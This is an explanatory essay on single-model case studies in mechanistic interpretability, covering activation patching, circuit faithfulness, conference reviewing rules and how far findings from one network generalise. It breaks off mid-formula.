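# Single-model case studies in interpretability and the demand that results hold across models

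## What a single-model study is, and what the dispute is about

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. Much of this research consists of single-model case studies, in which a team picks a trained model and a narrow piece of its behaviour, then works out which internal parts produce that behaviour and how. A well-known example is the 2022 study of indirect object identification, which traced how the language model GPT-2 small chooses the correct one of two names to finish a sentence.

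When researchers submit such work to a conference, reviewers often object that the result comes from one model or one dataset. Some researchers think this objection is needed to guard against overclaiming. Others think it discourages the slow work of understanding any particular network.

### How a transformer predicts the next word

Most of the language models in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in between.

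The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which every later component adds to. The components are arranged in layers, each containing a set of attention heads and a block of neurons.

An attention head moves information between positions. For the position i, it computes a weight a(i, j) for the current position and each earlier one, multiplies the vector x(j) at each of those positions by a learned matrix W, and adds up the results:

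head output at i = Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · W, summed over all j ≤ i

The attention weights depend on the text. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the preceding token copies information about each token to the position of the next one.

The block of neurons, called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) or feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Each neuron measures how strongly the stream at that position matches a learned pattern, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the function's output.

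After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since every component only adds to the stream, each logit is a sum (leaving aside a normalising step):

logit = share of the starting vector + shares of all heads + shares of all MLPs

This lets a researcher calculate how much one head directly raises the score of one word, but researchers need experiments to find out what the head contributes through later components that use its output.

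### Circuits and the experiments that find them

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with their connections, said to carry out a particular task. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) represent the network as a graph, with heads, MLPs or finer units as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. They define a circuit as any part of this graph whose elements jointly contribute to a behaviour. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) say that a circuit must closely replicate the full model's performance on a narrow task.

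The simplest way to test whether a component matters is ablation, which means removing its output and seeing what changes. Researchers either set the output to zero or replace it with its average over a dataset. Both methods are imprecise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's activations (the numbers its components produce on a given input) encode several facts at once: that the text is in English, that it concerns the location of a landmark, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation can destroy any of these, so a drop in performance doesn't show which one mattered.

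Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another input that differs in a chosen respect. For example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting the output of one component, such as an MLP, with the saved value. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark is in the prompt. The experimenter repeats this for every component of interest. To find where the model represents the prompt's language, the experimenter instead saves activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

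Patching can run in two directions, and they can produce different results. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". No other component affects this completion. The corrupted prompt is made of random words.

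- Patch corrupted activations into the clean run, one component at a time. Both the head and the neuron break the completion, so both are necessary.
- Patch clean activations into the corrupted run. Only the neuron restores "Prize". Restoring the head brings back "Nobel", but the neuron still meets a random word where "Peace" should be.

An experimenter who ran only the second test would miss the head, so even in a circuit with two parts, which parts are found depends on the experiment.

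Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ask about its faithfulness: how closely the circuit, run alone, reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. To run it alone, they overwrite everything outside it with activations from a corrupted prompt. One common kind of score places the result on a scale between the corrupted run and the full model:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − corrupted run) / (full model − corrupted run)

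Suppose the measure is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and it is 4 in the full model, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 for the circuit alone. The circuit recovers 6 of the 8 points between the corrupted run and the full model, so its score is 0.75. Real circuits are about that incomplete. Barez and colleagues say that circuits usually explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, and that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

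All these results depend on the prompts used. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching supports no claim about the model's behaviour outside the experiment's prompt distribution. The question of generality therefore arises even within a single model.

### What makes it a different model

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data. Changing any of these produces a different instance, though some changes are much larger than others.

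The smallest change is a different random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, including the starting weights. Two siblings that differ only in seed have the same layout and learn from the same text, but they may use different heads for the same job, because nothing in the standard architecture distinguishes one head from the others in its layer. There is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in both siblings, so "the same circuit" cannot mean the same list of head numbers. Trott's minimum standard is that the components perform the same function, wherever they are in the network.

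Changing a model's size changes the number of layers, the number of heads or the width of the stream, so the parts of the two models no longer match one to one, even in the architecture. A model family is a set of models that share a design and a training recipe. Pythia, a family built for research, includes nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes it convenient for varying one thing at a time. Moving to another family usually changes several things at once: the training text, how text is split into tokens, and the details of the attention and MLP blocks. If a circuit isn't found in the new family, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

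A change of architecture can remove the parts that a finding mentions. Mamba and RWKV, two alternatives to the transformer, replace attention with a hidden state that the model updates as it processes the text. These models have no attention heads, so anyone testing a claim about attention heads in them must first restate it in terms of what the heads do.

### What a request for generality can mean

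"Does this generalise?" can be any of several questions, and they differ greatly in what they cost to answer.

| What varies | What stays fixed | What the reviewer wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The model and the task | Does the circuit do the same job when the wording changes? |
| Dataset | The model, or at least its design | Does the finding hold on text or data from another source? |
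| Seed | Architecture, size, training data | Would a second training run produce the same mechanism? |
| Size | The family and its recipe | Do smaller and larger models have it too? |
| Family | The broad architecture | Do models with other designs and data have it? |
| The network under study | The research method | Does the technique work elsewhere, whatever it finds there? |

The last row concerns the tool, while the others concern the finding. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) treat these as separate questions and regard both as open. Patching might work well in a second network but reveal a different circuit there, so the method would transfer without the finding. Sharkey and colleagues also observe that the vast majority of work has covered three groups of models (convolutional image networks, text models based on BERT and text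 models based on GPT), and that most of it does not separate observations specific to one model from those that are not.

A request for "more seeds" is also ambiguous. It may mean studying sibling models trained from different seeds, or repeating the analysis on the same model, since some interpretability tools are themselves small networks with random starting weights. Barez and colleagues use the second sense when they propose cross-seed agreement as a measure of stability, which involves running the method several times with different seeds and comparing the features or circuits it finds. They pair it with a paraphrase test, which checks whether intervening on a component has the same effect when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. An author can meet both checks while studying only one model.

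### How conference review works

Several reviewers, usually researchers in the same field, each write an assessment of a submission and score it. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024), which govern reviewing for conferences on language processing, call for three reviews of each paper and one meta-review, a summary with a recommendation. The authors answer the reviews in a rebuttal, and the reviewers may then change their scores. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the rebuttal and recommends acceptance or rejection. The organisers of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, told area chairs in *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) that their judgment largely determines the programme. NeurIPS also told its 2025 reviewers that consensus among them is valuable but not mandatory, so one reviewer's complaint that a paper studies only one model need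 not lead to rejection. NeurIPS (2026) released reviews on July 22, took rebuttals until July 27 and closed the discussion with authors on August 3. In that time a team can run new prompts through a model it already knows, but it is unlikely to be able to analyse a second model by hand.

### The case for breadth and the case for depth

Trott's argument for studying more than one model starts from sampling. Most interpretability researchers want to know how language models work in general, and the network they study is a sample from that population. If they find a circuit in GPT-2, they need to say which other models have it and what justifies the extrapolation. Otherwise, readers may mistake one network's quirk for a fact about networks. Trott cites cognitive science as a warning, because researchers there long drew conclusions about human thought from an overrepresented group, English speakers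 in Western, industrialised countries. Selective reporting is another concern. Barez and colleagues complain that papers often present carefully selected examples, or behaviours on which a method does well, and may leave out failures. Choosing a second model in advance gives an author less room to do this. Testing more models also matters in practice, since an intervention that steers one model successfully may do nothing useful in another.

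The case for studying one model in depth rests on the labour involved. Mechanistic analysis takes researcher time as well as computing power, and Barez and colleagues list complex experiments and slow iteration among its demands. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes much of the research as painstaking even though it uses toy models, chosen because they are easier to interpret. When a team has a fixed number of months, each added model leaves less time for the first. Measuring one score in ten networks may show that something recurs without explaining what it is or how it works. Rewarding breadth would also favour mechanisms that are easy to measure automatically, whether or not they are the most worth understanding. Sometimes the comparison is impossible because, as Trott acknowledges, most models have no publicly available versions trained with other seeds.

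How sharply the two compete depends on which part of the work has to be repeated. Edge attribution patching, an automated technique, estimates the importance of every connection in a network from two forward passes and one backward pass, so repeating it on a sibling model takes little compute. Most of the labour goes into working out what each important component does and testing that account, which the technique does not do. Better automation would narrow this gap. Trott considers the objection that it will make generalisation unnecessary, since anyone could then analyse each new model afresh, and replies that researchers would still need some account of which models resemble which, if only to make sense of the results.

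The universality hypothesis is the conjecture that different networks learn similar features and circuits. If it holds, careful work on one network teaches something about the rest. Otherwise, each important model needs its own study. Trott grants that researchers who only want to describe an individual case need not worry about generality, but doubts that most of the field has that goal.

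## What reviewers ask for and what conferences tell them

ACL Rolling Review gives its reviewers detailed rules on when to ask for more experiments. Its guidelines list bad reviewing habits under codes starting with H (for heuristic) and common faults in papers under codes such as M (methodology) and R (results). The complaint that a paper studies only one model can be a bad reviewing habit or can identify a real fault, depending on what the paper claims.

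### Rules that restrain reviewers

Four of the H entries bear directly on single-model studies.

- H13 concerns extra experiments. Reviewers can always think of one more, but a paper needs only enough evidence for the claim it makes. Anything further belongs under suggestions, not under reasons to reject. A reviewer who considers an experiment essential has to explain why the claim isn't valid without it.
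- H14 concerns closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. A reviewer may ask for a comparison with one only if it bears directly on the authors' claim. In mechanistic interpretability the request is often impossible to meet anyway, because outside researchers can't record or patch the activations of a model they can only query.
- H15 concerns the reviewer who would have written a different paper. "You should have used Llama instead of GPT-2" is a weakness only if the authors' choice stops them from answering their question, if their framing is misleading, or if the question isn't worth asking.
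- H16 concerns limitations. Most of these conferences require a section on them, and reviewers should not simply copy it into their list of weaknesses. If the authors admit that they studied one model, a reviewer who wants to reject the paper for it still has to argue that this invalidates the work.

ACL Rolling Review considers H13 particularly damaging for short papers, which have four pages instead of eight. Its rule about languages, H10, works much like a rule about models. For example, reviewers sometimes doubt a result because the authors tested only German, and the organisers point out that the same doubt applies to work that tests only English.

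Since October 2024, authors have been able to report a review that breaks these rules. The area chair judges the complaint and takes it into account in the meta-review. Reviewers must also justify a low soundness score in the text of the review.

### Rules that restrain authors

Under M4, authors must explain why they chose their models, and the explanation must fit the scope of their claims. ACL Rolling Review accepts that every paper covers a limited number of models. A reviewer who would have picked others should accept the choice if it suits the claim. "We used GPT-2 small because sibling models are available for follow-up work" is one such explanation. "Earlier papers used it" is weaker, since another entry, G2, allows reviewers to challenge a method that authors defend only by precedent.

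R2 applies when the sample does not represent the population the claim covers. One example is "LLMs of a certain size != LLMs", where LLM stands for large language model. By that standard, a team overreaches if it finds a circuit in GPT-2 small and claims to have shown how language models work. Adding three more models of the same size would not fix the problem, because the claim would still cover far larger models.

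A less obvious entry, M2, distinguishes reproducibility from replicability, which people often confuse. Reproducibility means that someone can rerun the same experiment and get roughly the same results. Replicability means getting similar results after reimplementing the method, or on different models or data. Of the two, reviewers score only reproducibility, so a well-documented study of one network can earn full marks for it.

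The limits on reviewers and authors come from the same test. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers that they could say "it would be nice to add X" about most papers, and that the criticism is valid only if the paper's argument depends on X.

### One experiment, two abstracts

Suppose a team studies how a language model closes brackets in computer code. The team could describe its work narrowly:

> We study how Pythia-410M predicts when to close a bracket in Python code. On 2,000 prompts built from 20 templates, a circuit of six attention heads recovers 85% of the model's preference for the correct bracket. We chose this model because versions trained from other seeds are publicly available. We have not tested whether they contain the same circuit.

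Or it could describe the same experiments like this:

> We show how language models keep track of nested structure. Six attention heads count the open brackets and recover 85% of performance. Our findings explain a common source of errors in generated code and offer a way to correct them.

Both abstracts are invented. A reviewer who follows the guidelines would treat requests for further work quite differently in the two cases.

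| Request | Narrow abstract | Sweeping abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on another model | A suggestion, since the claim names one model | Necessary, unless the authors shrink the claim |
| Compare with a closed commercial model | A suggestion, and probably impossible | Still hard to justify, since open models of several sizes and families could test the claim |
| Use real code as well as templates | Necessary, since the claim covers Python code | Necessary |
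| Show that the heads count brackets | Not needed, since the authors don't claim it | Necessary |
| Correct some errors by intervening on the heads | Not needed | Necessary |

Even with the narrow abstract, a reviewer can fairly ask for prompts from other sources. The abstract's claim covers Python code in general, but the experiments used only prompts made from 20 templates.

Analysing more models or rewriting the sweeping abstract can satisfy a reviewer. The analysis may take months, while the rewrite takes an afternoon. The abstract could also make the intermediate claim that at least one language model closes brackets in this way, for which a single sound example is enough.

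Since February 2025 ACL Rolling Review has asked reviewers for three scores, for soundness, excitement and overall recommendation. Rewriting a paper to make a narrower claim makes it sounder, but a reviewer may find it less exciting to learn about Pythia-410M than about language models in general. The organisers say that excitement reflects personal taste and needs no explicit reasons. They do tell reviewers in H9 that a paper can make a big contribution to a narrow subfield, but a reviewer can still give a low excitement score without mentioning the number of models. So the rules make it harder to call a single-model study unsound but do much less to stop a reviewer from finding it unimportant.

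### How often reviewers ask for too much

Researchers in the field call it "lazy thinking" when reviewers dismiss papers on the strength of such habits. In *LAZYREVIEW: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which habits are most common. They used GPT-4 to extract 1,776 passages that looked like lazy thinking from the "weaknesses" sections of 684 reviews, which covered 476 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review in 2022. Researchers with reviewing experience then labelled 500 of the passages. The most frequent of the 16 categories was a request for extra experiments without proper justification, followed by complaints about novelty and about language errors.

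These are counts of suspicious passages, so they don't show what share of all reviews contain such a request. GPT-4 also flagged too many passages. In a check of 100 passages, only about three quarters of those it had flagged were lazy thinking.

The labellers often disagreed as well. With the official guidelines, their agreement was 0.31 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.52 after Purkayastha and colleagues expanded the descriptions and added examples. If experienced readers struggle to agree on which rule a comment breaks, reviewers probably struggle to apply the rules to their own reviews.

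Single-model studies raise a further difficulty because the labellers worked from the reviews, not the papers. They could see when a reviewer gave no reason for wanting another experiment, but they couldn't check whether the paper's claim needed it. A reviewer who wrote only "please test a second model" about the sweeping bracket abstract would be right, but the comment might still be labelled lazy.

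A follow-up study with similar findings, *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Purkayastha, Wan and colleagues, 2026), labelled 100 reviews, half from ACL Rolling Review in 2022 and half from EMNLP 2024, another language-processing conference. The dominant kinds of lazy thinking were requests for extra experiments and complaints that the authors should have done something else. In one example, which is close to the dispute over single-model studies, a reviewer called a paper's experiments weak, saying that the authors had tested only Gemma and ignored other models such as GPT-4. According to the reviewed paper's abstract, the authors had tested five models, including a version of GPT-4.

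*Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) found that these heuristics accounted for 24.3% of the problems authors reported with reviews, even though the guidelines had warned against them since 2021. The figure covers every heuristic, from "too simple" to "not surprising", with no separate count for requests for extra experiments. ACL also found that authors objected most to reviews with low scores and long lists of reasons to reject, so lazy comments in favourable reviews would often have gone unreported.

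### Checking reviews automatically

In 2026 the organisers began to offer reviewers a tool called REVAS, which comments on a draft review before the authors see it. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, built it. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) explains that reviewers may paste in their list of weaknesses and that they decide what to do with the feedback. The tool has no role in scores or decisions.

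In the March 2026 round, REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. It then checked only general qualities, such as whether a comment was specific and authors could act on it, so the count doesn't show how many requests for experiments were unreasonable. The May version added 10 of the 17 heuristics then on the list, including all four that protect single-model studies (H13 to H16). The March reviews improved after editing, but REVAS itself measured the improvement. ACL Rolling Review plans to check next whether authors report fewer problems.

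REVAS is confidential by design and receives only the review, not the submission. It can therefore detect that a reviewer asked for another model without giving a reason, but it can't determine whether the paper's claim depends on results from another model. At best, it prompts the reviewer to check.

Such prompts may still help. In a controlled experiment by Purkayastha and colleagues, people rewrote reviews using feedback from a different system, and the number of problems fell by up to 92.4%. That system can use the paper's abstract, which is how it detected the mistake about Gemma. An abstract is often enough to show that a request doesn't match a claim, but not to settle whether the experiments support the claim.

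### What other conferences tell reviewers

The large machine-learning conferences have looser rules. ICLR told its 2026 reviewers that they could ask for additional experiments if these were limited in scope, validated existing results more thoroughly and did not change the submission significantly. Testing a known circuit on a new set of prompts easily fits that description, but reverse-engineering a second network arguably doesn't, since it could double the content of the paper.

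The same guide includes a sample review that ICLR presents as a good example. The reviewer leans towards accepting a paper on reinforcement learning, but lists the lack of certain comparisons in multiple domains among the points to address. The reviewer doesn't say which of the paper's claims needs them. Under H13, the comment would probably belong among the suggestions. A new reviewer learning from this example may well conclude that a good review asks for breadth.

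ICML addressed scope more directly, asking its 2026 reviewers to consider whether a paper's impact is broad or specialised and whether that is appropriate for the contribution. It also told them to reward authors for being open about limitations, and to ask only questions whose answers could change their evaluation. These instructions favour a narrow study with honest claims, but the scoring scale works somewhat against it. A "weak accept" (4 out of 6) is for solid work with weaknesses that limit its impact, and the scale gives limited evaluation as an example. The description doesn't tie the amount of evaluation needed to the claim, so a reviewer could follow the form and still give a careful single-model study a 4.

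NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to declare a type of contribution so that reviewers can adjust their expectations. The types are theory, use-inspired work, negative results, "concept and feasibility" (a high-risk idea with preliminary results) and a general category for everything else. None is specifically for detailed case studies. A team testing a risky new method on one network might choose "concept and feasibility", for which NeurIPS sets a high bar, but an ordinary circuit analysis would go into the general category.

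CoRL, a conference on robot learning, has told reviewers not to ask for additional experiments, according to its *Instruction for rebuttal*. Authors may ignore any such request, and area chairs must not hold that against them. The reply has to fit on one page. These rules protect authors from open-ended demands, but they also prevent authors from filling even one important gap in a paper during review.

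Conferences also differ in how much time and space they give authors to add new results. For ICLR 2026, the discussion between authors and reviewers ran from November 11 to December 3, and authors could revise the paper during that time. ICLR 2027 lets authors expand the paper from nine pages to ten at this stage to add new results and discussion. ICML's discussion lasted two weeks, with three rounds of messages of at most 5,000 characters each.

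### The public record on three circuit papers

*Interpretability in the Wild*, accepted at ICLR 2023, studies indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to the programme chairs, the reviewers' two major concerns were that the limitations section was too thin and that a few claims were overstated or poorly supported. The chairs asked for a more critical account of the limitations and for changes to the wording throughout. They did not list the lack of a second model as a major concern.

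One critical reviewer pointed out that the authors had misdescribed their task. They had written as though GPT-2 small had to predict "Mary", but they measured whether it gave "Mary" a higher score than "John", which it can do even when it assigns both names a low probability. The authors corrected the definition.

The reviewer also questioned the use of averages to compare the circuit with the full model. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 2 points above it on another, while the circuit alone scores it 2 points above and then 4. Both average 3, so the circuit looks perfect, though it is off by 2 points on each prompt. Averaging the size of the error on each prompt would show the 2-point error.

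In this case, peer review restrained overclaiming through close reading of work on one network. Running the same analysis on five networks would have repeated both mistakes in each. This is evidence against using the number of models as a proxy for rigour, although one paper can't show how reviewers usually behave.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took up an objection about size in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* They observed that existing circuit analyses used small models far from the state of the art, so they studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Their study tests whether the methods work on a large network, but because it too covers only one model, it leaves open whether a related model, or another company's, would answer in the same way.

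*Copy Suppression*, a 2023 paper on a single attention head in GPT-2 small, argues that the head has one main role across the entire training distribution, which is to lower the score of a word that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text. The paper reports that this role explains 76.9% of the head's impact. A reviewer could reasonably ask whether the account holds on many kinds of text, because the paper claims that it does. A request for a second model would need a separate justification.

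There appears to be no published count of how often reviewers of interpretability papers ask for another model, how often authors comply, or how often a refusal leads to rejection. The figures on lazy thinking come from language processing as a whole. They make it likely that interpretability authors also face unjustified requests, but they don't show how many.

### What authors do with a request

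Authors usually have a week or two to respond. Reviewers have little reason to believe a promise to add a model to the final version, so experienced authors advise newcomers to run a requested experiment if it is quick. They also advise estimating how long it will take first, since experiments often take much longer than a written answer. At ICLR, where authors can upload a revised paper, a serious new experiment seems to change scores more often than elsewhere.

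This gives authors a motive to comply even when the guidelines support them. The team with the bracket circuit could quote H13 and argue that the paper's claim concerns one model, or it could use the week to run an automated method on a sibling model and report one score in an appendix. That score might satisfy the reviewer without explaining how the sibling closes brackets. How often this happens is unknown.

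Arguing with a reviewer can work, because an area chair can discount an unreasonable one. Authors therefore often write with the area chair in mind and quote supportive comments from the other reviewers. An author who can show that the claim doesn't depend on the missing model has a good case to make to the area chair.

### How much chance is involved

Even a complete set of reviews would be hard to interpret, because reviewers disagree so much. In a randomised experiment at NeurIPS, two committees independently judged the same papers, and one rejected about half of those the other had picked as spotlights, a distinction for especially good work. Chance seems to matter less for weak papers. Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki, in *ACL'23 Peer Review Policies*, told reviewers that the NeurIPS experiment had shown low-quality papers to be fairly easy to identify, while reviewers often disagree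 about papers above a certain threshold.

Review scores for interpretability papers show a similar spread. Alice Rigg listed interpretability submissions to ICLR 2025 with their scores, which can go up to 10. Among roughly the first hundred entries, about one paper in five received scores at least five points apart, such as a 3 and an 8. One paper on evaluating sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into simpler parts, received a 3, two 8s and two 10s.

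Among the papers on the list, promising breadth did not guarantee good scores. *Towards Universality*, which compares mechanisms across architectures, averaged 6.0. *Generalization from Starvation*, whose subtitle also refers to universality, got a 3 from all four reviewers. Two papers about networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban averaged 3.5 and 6.5. These are only a handful of cases, and the scores reflect everything about each paper, including the quality of its writing.

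With this much noise, an author whose single-model paper is rejected can't infer that the single model was the reason, even if a reviewer mentioned it. Another set of reviewers might have accepted the same paper. Measuring the objection's effect would require comparing many papers of similar quality or randomly assigning reviewers different instructions.

### Reviews written with AI

Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,678 in 2014 to 17,491 in 2024, according to figures that Purkayastha and colleagues cite, and the number of qualified reviewers has not kept up. Tired reviewers may fall back on stock objections, which a language model can supply. "Please evaluate on more models" is easy to write because it fits nearly any paper and requires no understanding of the circuit being studied.

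Conferences have responded differently to reviewers' use of language models. For 2026, ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use and held them responsible for the result. ICML assigned each reviewer a policy on language model use, and reviewers who broke it risked having their own papers rejected. ACL Rolling Review may bar people from submitting to the next round for offences that include machine-generated reviews.

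By contrast, AAAI, a general AI conference, added one AI-generated review to two human-written reviews in the first phase of reviewing for its 2026 meeting. The AI review contained no ratings or recommendations. The pilot could in principle help answer the question about generality, since the organisers have human and AI reviews of the same papers. They could count how often requests for more models appear in each kind and check whether the papers' claims require them.

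Language models may not yet make this judgement reliably. When Purkayastha and colleagues asked open language models to detect the problems that the guidelines describe, even the best model missed at least 56% of the common problems. They tested models of up to 20 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the figure is not a good guide to what current systems can do.

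### Papers that leave no review

Published reviews give a skewed picture of the demand for generality. ICLR publishes its reviews whatever the decision, but ICML publishes reviews of a rejected paper only if its authors agree, and NeurIPS offers a similar choice. A collection of public reviews from ICML and NeurIPS would therefore leave out some rejected papers. If the objection that a paper covers only one model often contributes to rejection, many of the reviews that raise it would be missing.

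Researchers also anticipate what reviewers will want. A team that expects reviewers to object to results from a single model may add two more models before submitting. Another team may switch to a behaviour that is easier to measure in many networks. A student may drop a year-long study of one model because it seems unlikely to get published. A count of review comments would miss all three of these changes. It would also miss evidence for the opposing argument, such as when authors make their claims more modest before submission because they fear a strict reviewer.

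Experiments on peer review could settle part of this. NeurIPS runs randomised trials of its review process every year, and it could give some reviewers CoRL's ban on requests for experiments, then compare scores and decisions. But authors would have finished their papers before the trial began, so the trial wouldn't show any effect on which projects people start. To study that, someone would have to ask researchers which projects they had abandoned or broadened, and why. Their answers would depend on memory, and they may blame reviewers for projects that failed for other reasons.

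## What can be inferred from one network

ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to ask for only as much evidence as a paper's claim needs. To apply that rule to a single-model study, reviewers need some idea of which claims one network can support.

### Five kinds of claim

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda sorts claims into five kinds in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*. Nanda writes that stronger claims make for more interesting papers but need better evidence. The table applies this scheme to the invented bracket-closing circuit from the previous section.

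| Kind of claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | At least one language model closes brackets with a circuit of six heads | One trustworthy example |
| Narrow | For catching bracket errors in Pythia-410M's Python code, monitoring these heads works best | A comparison with strong rival methods in that setting |
| Hedged | There is suggestive evidence that Pythia models close brackets this way | Some real evidence, and wording that matches its strength |
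| Systematic | Language models generally close brackets this way | A varied sample of models, chosen without regard to the result |
| Guarantee | Every transformer that closes brackets does it this way | A proof, since no sample of models is enough |

Nanda warns authors against showing only their most convincing examples, but makes an exception for existence claims, where one example is enough if readers can trust it. Establishing that trust is hard because a bug or an overlooked explanation can produce a striking result. Nanda recommends running experiments different enough that the result of one doesn't let you predict the result of the next. By that standard, working out a circuit from the weights and then confirming it by intervention may support an existence claim better than running one patching script on four models from the same family.

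A claim can also be broad in one respect and narrow in another. Nanda's team reverse-engineered a tiny transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). Nanda calls the result "a general claim, but about a specific model", because it covers how that network adds any pair of numbers but not how other networks do.

### What one case can settle

One sound finding can prove that something exists, refute a claim that something always holds, or do both. Nanda cites the study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small as an existence proof of self-repair, in which other attention heads partly take over when researchers remove the ones that normally do a job. The same finding refutes the assumption that removing an important part always does obvious damage, so anyone who uses ablation has to allow for self-repair, even though the evidence came from one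 network.

One case can't show how common something is. Finding self-repair in GPT-2 small is compatible with self-repair occurring in every language model or in only one in a hundred. One case also can't test a claim about how two things vary together, such as "larger models form this circuit earlier in training", because one model supplies only one data point.

Claims about mechanisms are hard to refute because a team that doesn't find a circuit in a second model may have missed it. In the hypothetical "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, for example, patching in one direction misses a head that patching in the other direction detects. Reports that a circuit is absent therefore need as much checking as reports that one was found.

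### Describing a case or looking for a law

Research is idiographic if it describes an individual case and nomothetic if it seeks general laws. Trott applies this distinction to interpretability. Mapping the circuit is enough if the goal is to explain how GPT-2 small picks the right name. But a researcher who wants to explain how language models in general do this is using GPT-2 small as a sample, and has to specify which models it represents.

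This population is hard to specify. It could be every training run that follows the GPT-2 recipe, every language model now in use, or every model that someone might build. The same evidence can be strong for the narrowest of these populations and nearly worthless for the widest. Trott adds that the models available for study aren't a representative sample of possible models, because companies and research groups built them for their own purposes.

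Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines reviewing a paper reporting that two "noun phrase heads" in layer 4 of Pythia-14M link adjectives to the nouns they describe. Head numbers are arbitrary, so we can't infer anything about a sibling model from the literal finding. To generalize, the researchers would have to propose a claim that could apply to other models, for example that some heads in the later layers link adjectives to nouns. A reviewer could then ask for evidence of that broader claim, or accept the literal one as a description of Pythia-14M.

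Trott quotes a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues as evidence that the field is looking for laws. They suggest that if the universality hypothesis is true in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to hope that the few models that matter most to society stop changing every year. The essay is good evidence of the field's ambitions, but it doesn't settle what each paper must do, because researchers can look for laws while many of their papers carefully describe single cases.

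Trott requires only that matching circuits perform the same function, but other similarities, such as forming at the same point in training, add confidence that they are the same. Trott responds to the objection that few developers release sibling models by arguing that a lack of evidence doesn't make the question less important, and suggests using open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2. That is fair, but an author who can't get the evidence can also choose not to make the general claim.

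### How much each extra model adds

A simple calculation shows how little a few models reveal about a population. Suppose, as an illustration, that a researcher draws n models independently and at random and finds the mechanism in all of them. Let p be the share of the population that lacks it. Each draw has a probability of 1 − p of turning up a model with the mechanism, so the chance that all n have it is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

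(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Models examined, all with the mechanism | Share that could still lack it (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

If a reviewer asks for a second model and it also has the mechanism, the 95% confidence upper bound on the share of models that lack it falls from 95% to 78%. That hardly justifies saying that models generally have the mechanism. To show with the same confidence that no more than one model in twenty lacks it, the researcher would need to find it in 59 models out of 59, which is too many to analyze by hand.

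Testing a second model is more useful for detecting a quirk of the first than for estimating how common a mechanism is. If nine models in ten lack the mechanism, a randomly chosen second model has a 90% chance of showing that the first is an exception. Finding a model without the mechanism would also refute any claim that all models have it. So an author who makes a sweeping claim has good reason to test one more model, but will still know little about how common the mechanism is if it turns up again.

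The same arithmetic applies to prompts, which are much easier to obtain than models. If the bracket circuit worked on 2,000 independently drawn prompts, the bound on its failure rate across prompts would be 0.15%. But the imaginary team made its prompts from 20 templates. If prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, the team has closer to 20 independent tests, and the bound is about 14%.

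### Why models from one family count for less

The nine seeds of a Pythia model share an architecture and training data, so they may all contain a mechanism for a reason that doesn't apply to other families. If all nine have it, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that at most 28% of further training runs of the same recipe would lack it. For model families in general, that bound is still 95%, because the researcher has examined only one family.

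Survey statisticians face the same difficulty when they interview several people from each household. Their usual correction divides the sample size by a factor that depends on how alike the members of a group are:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

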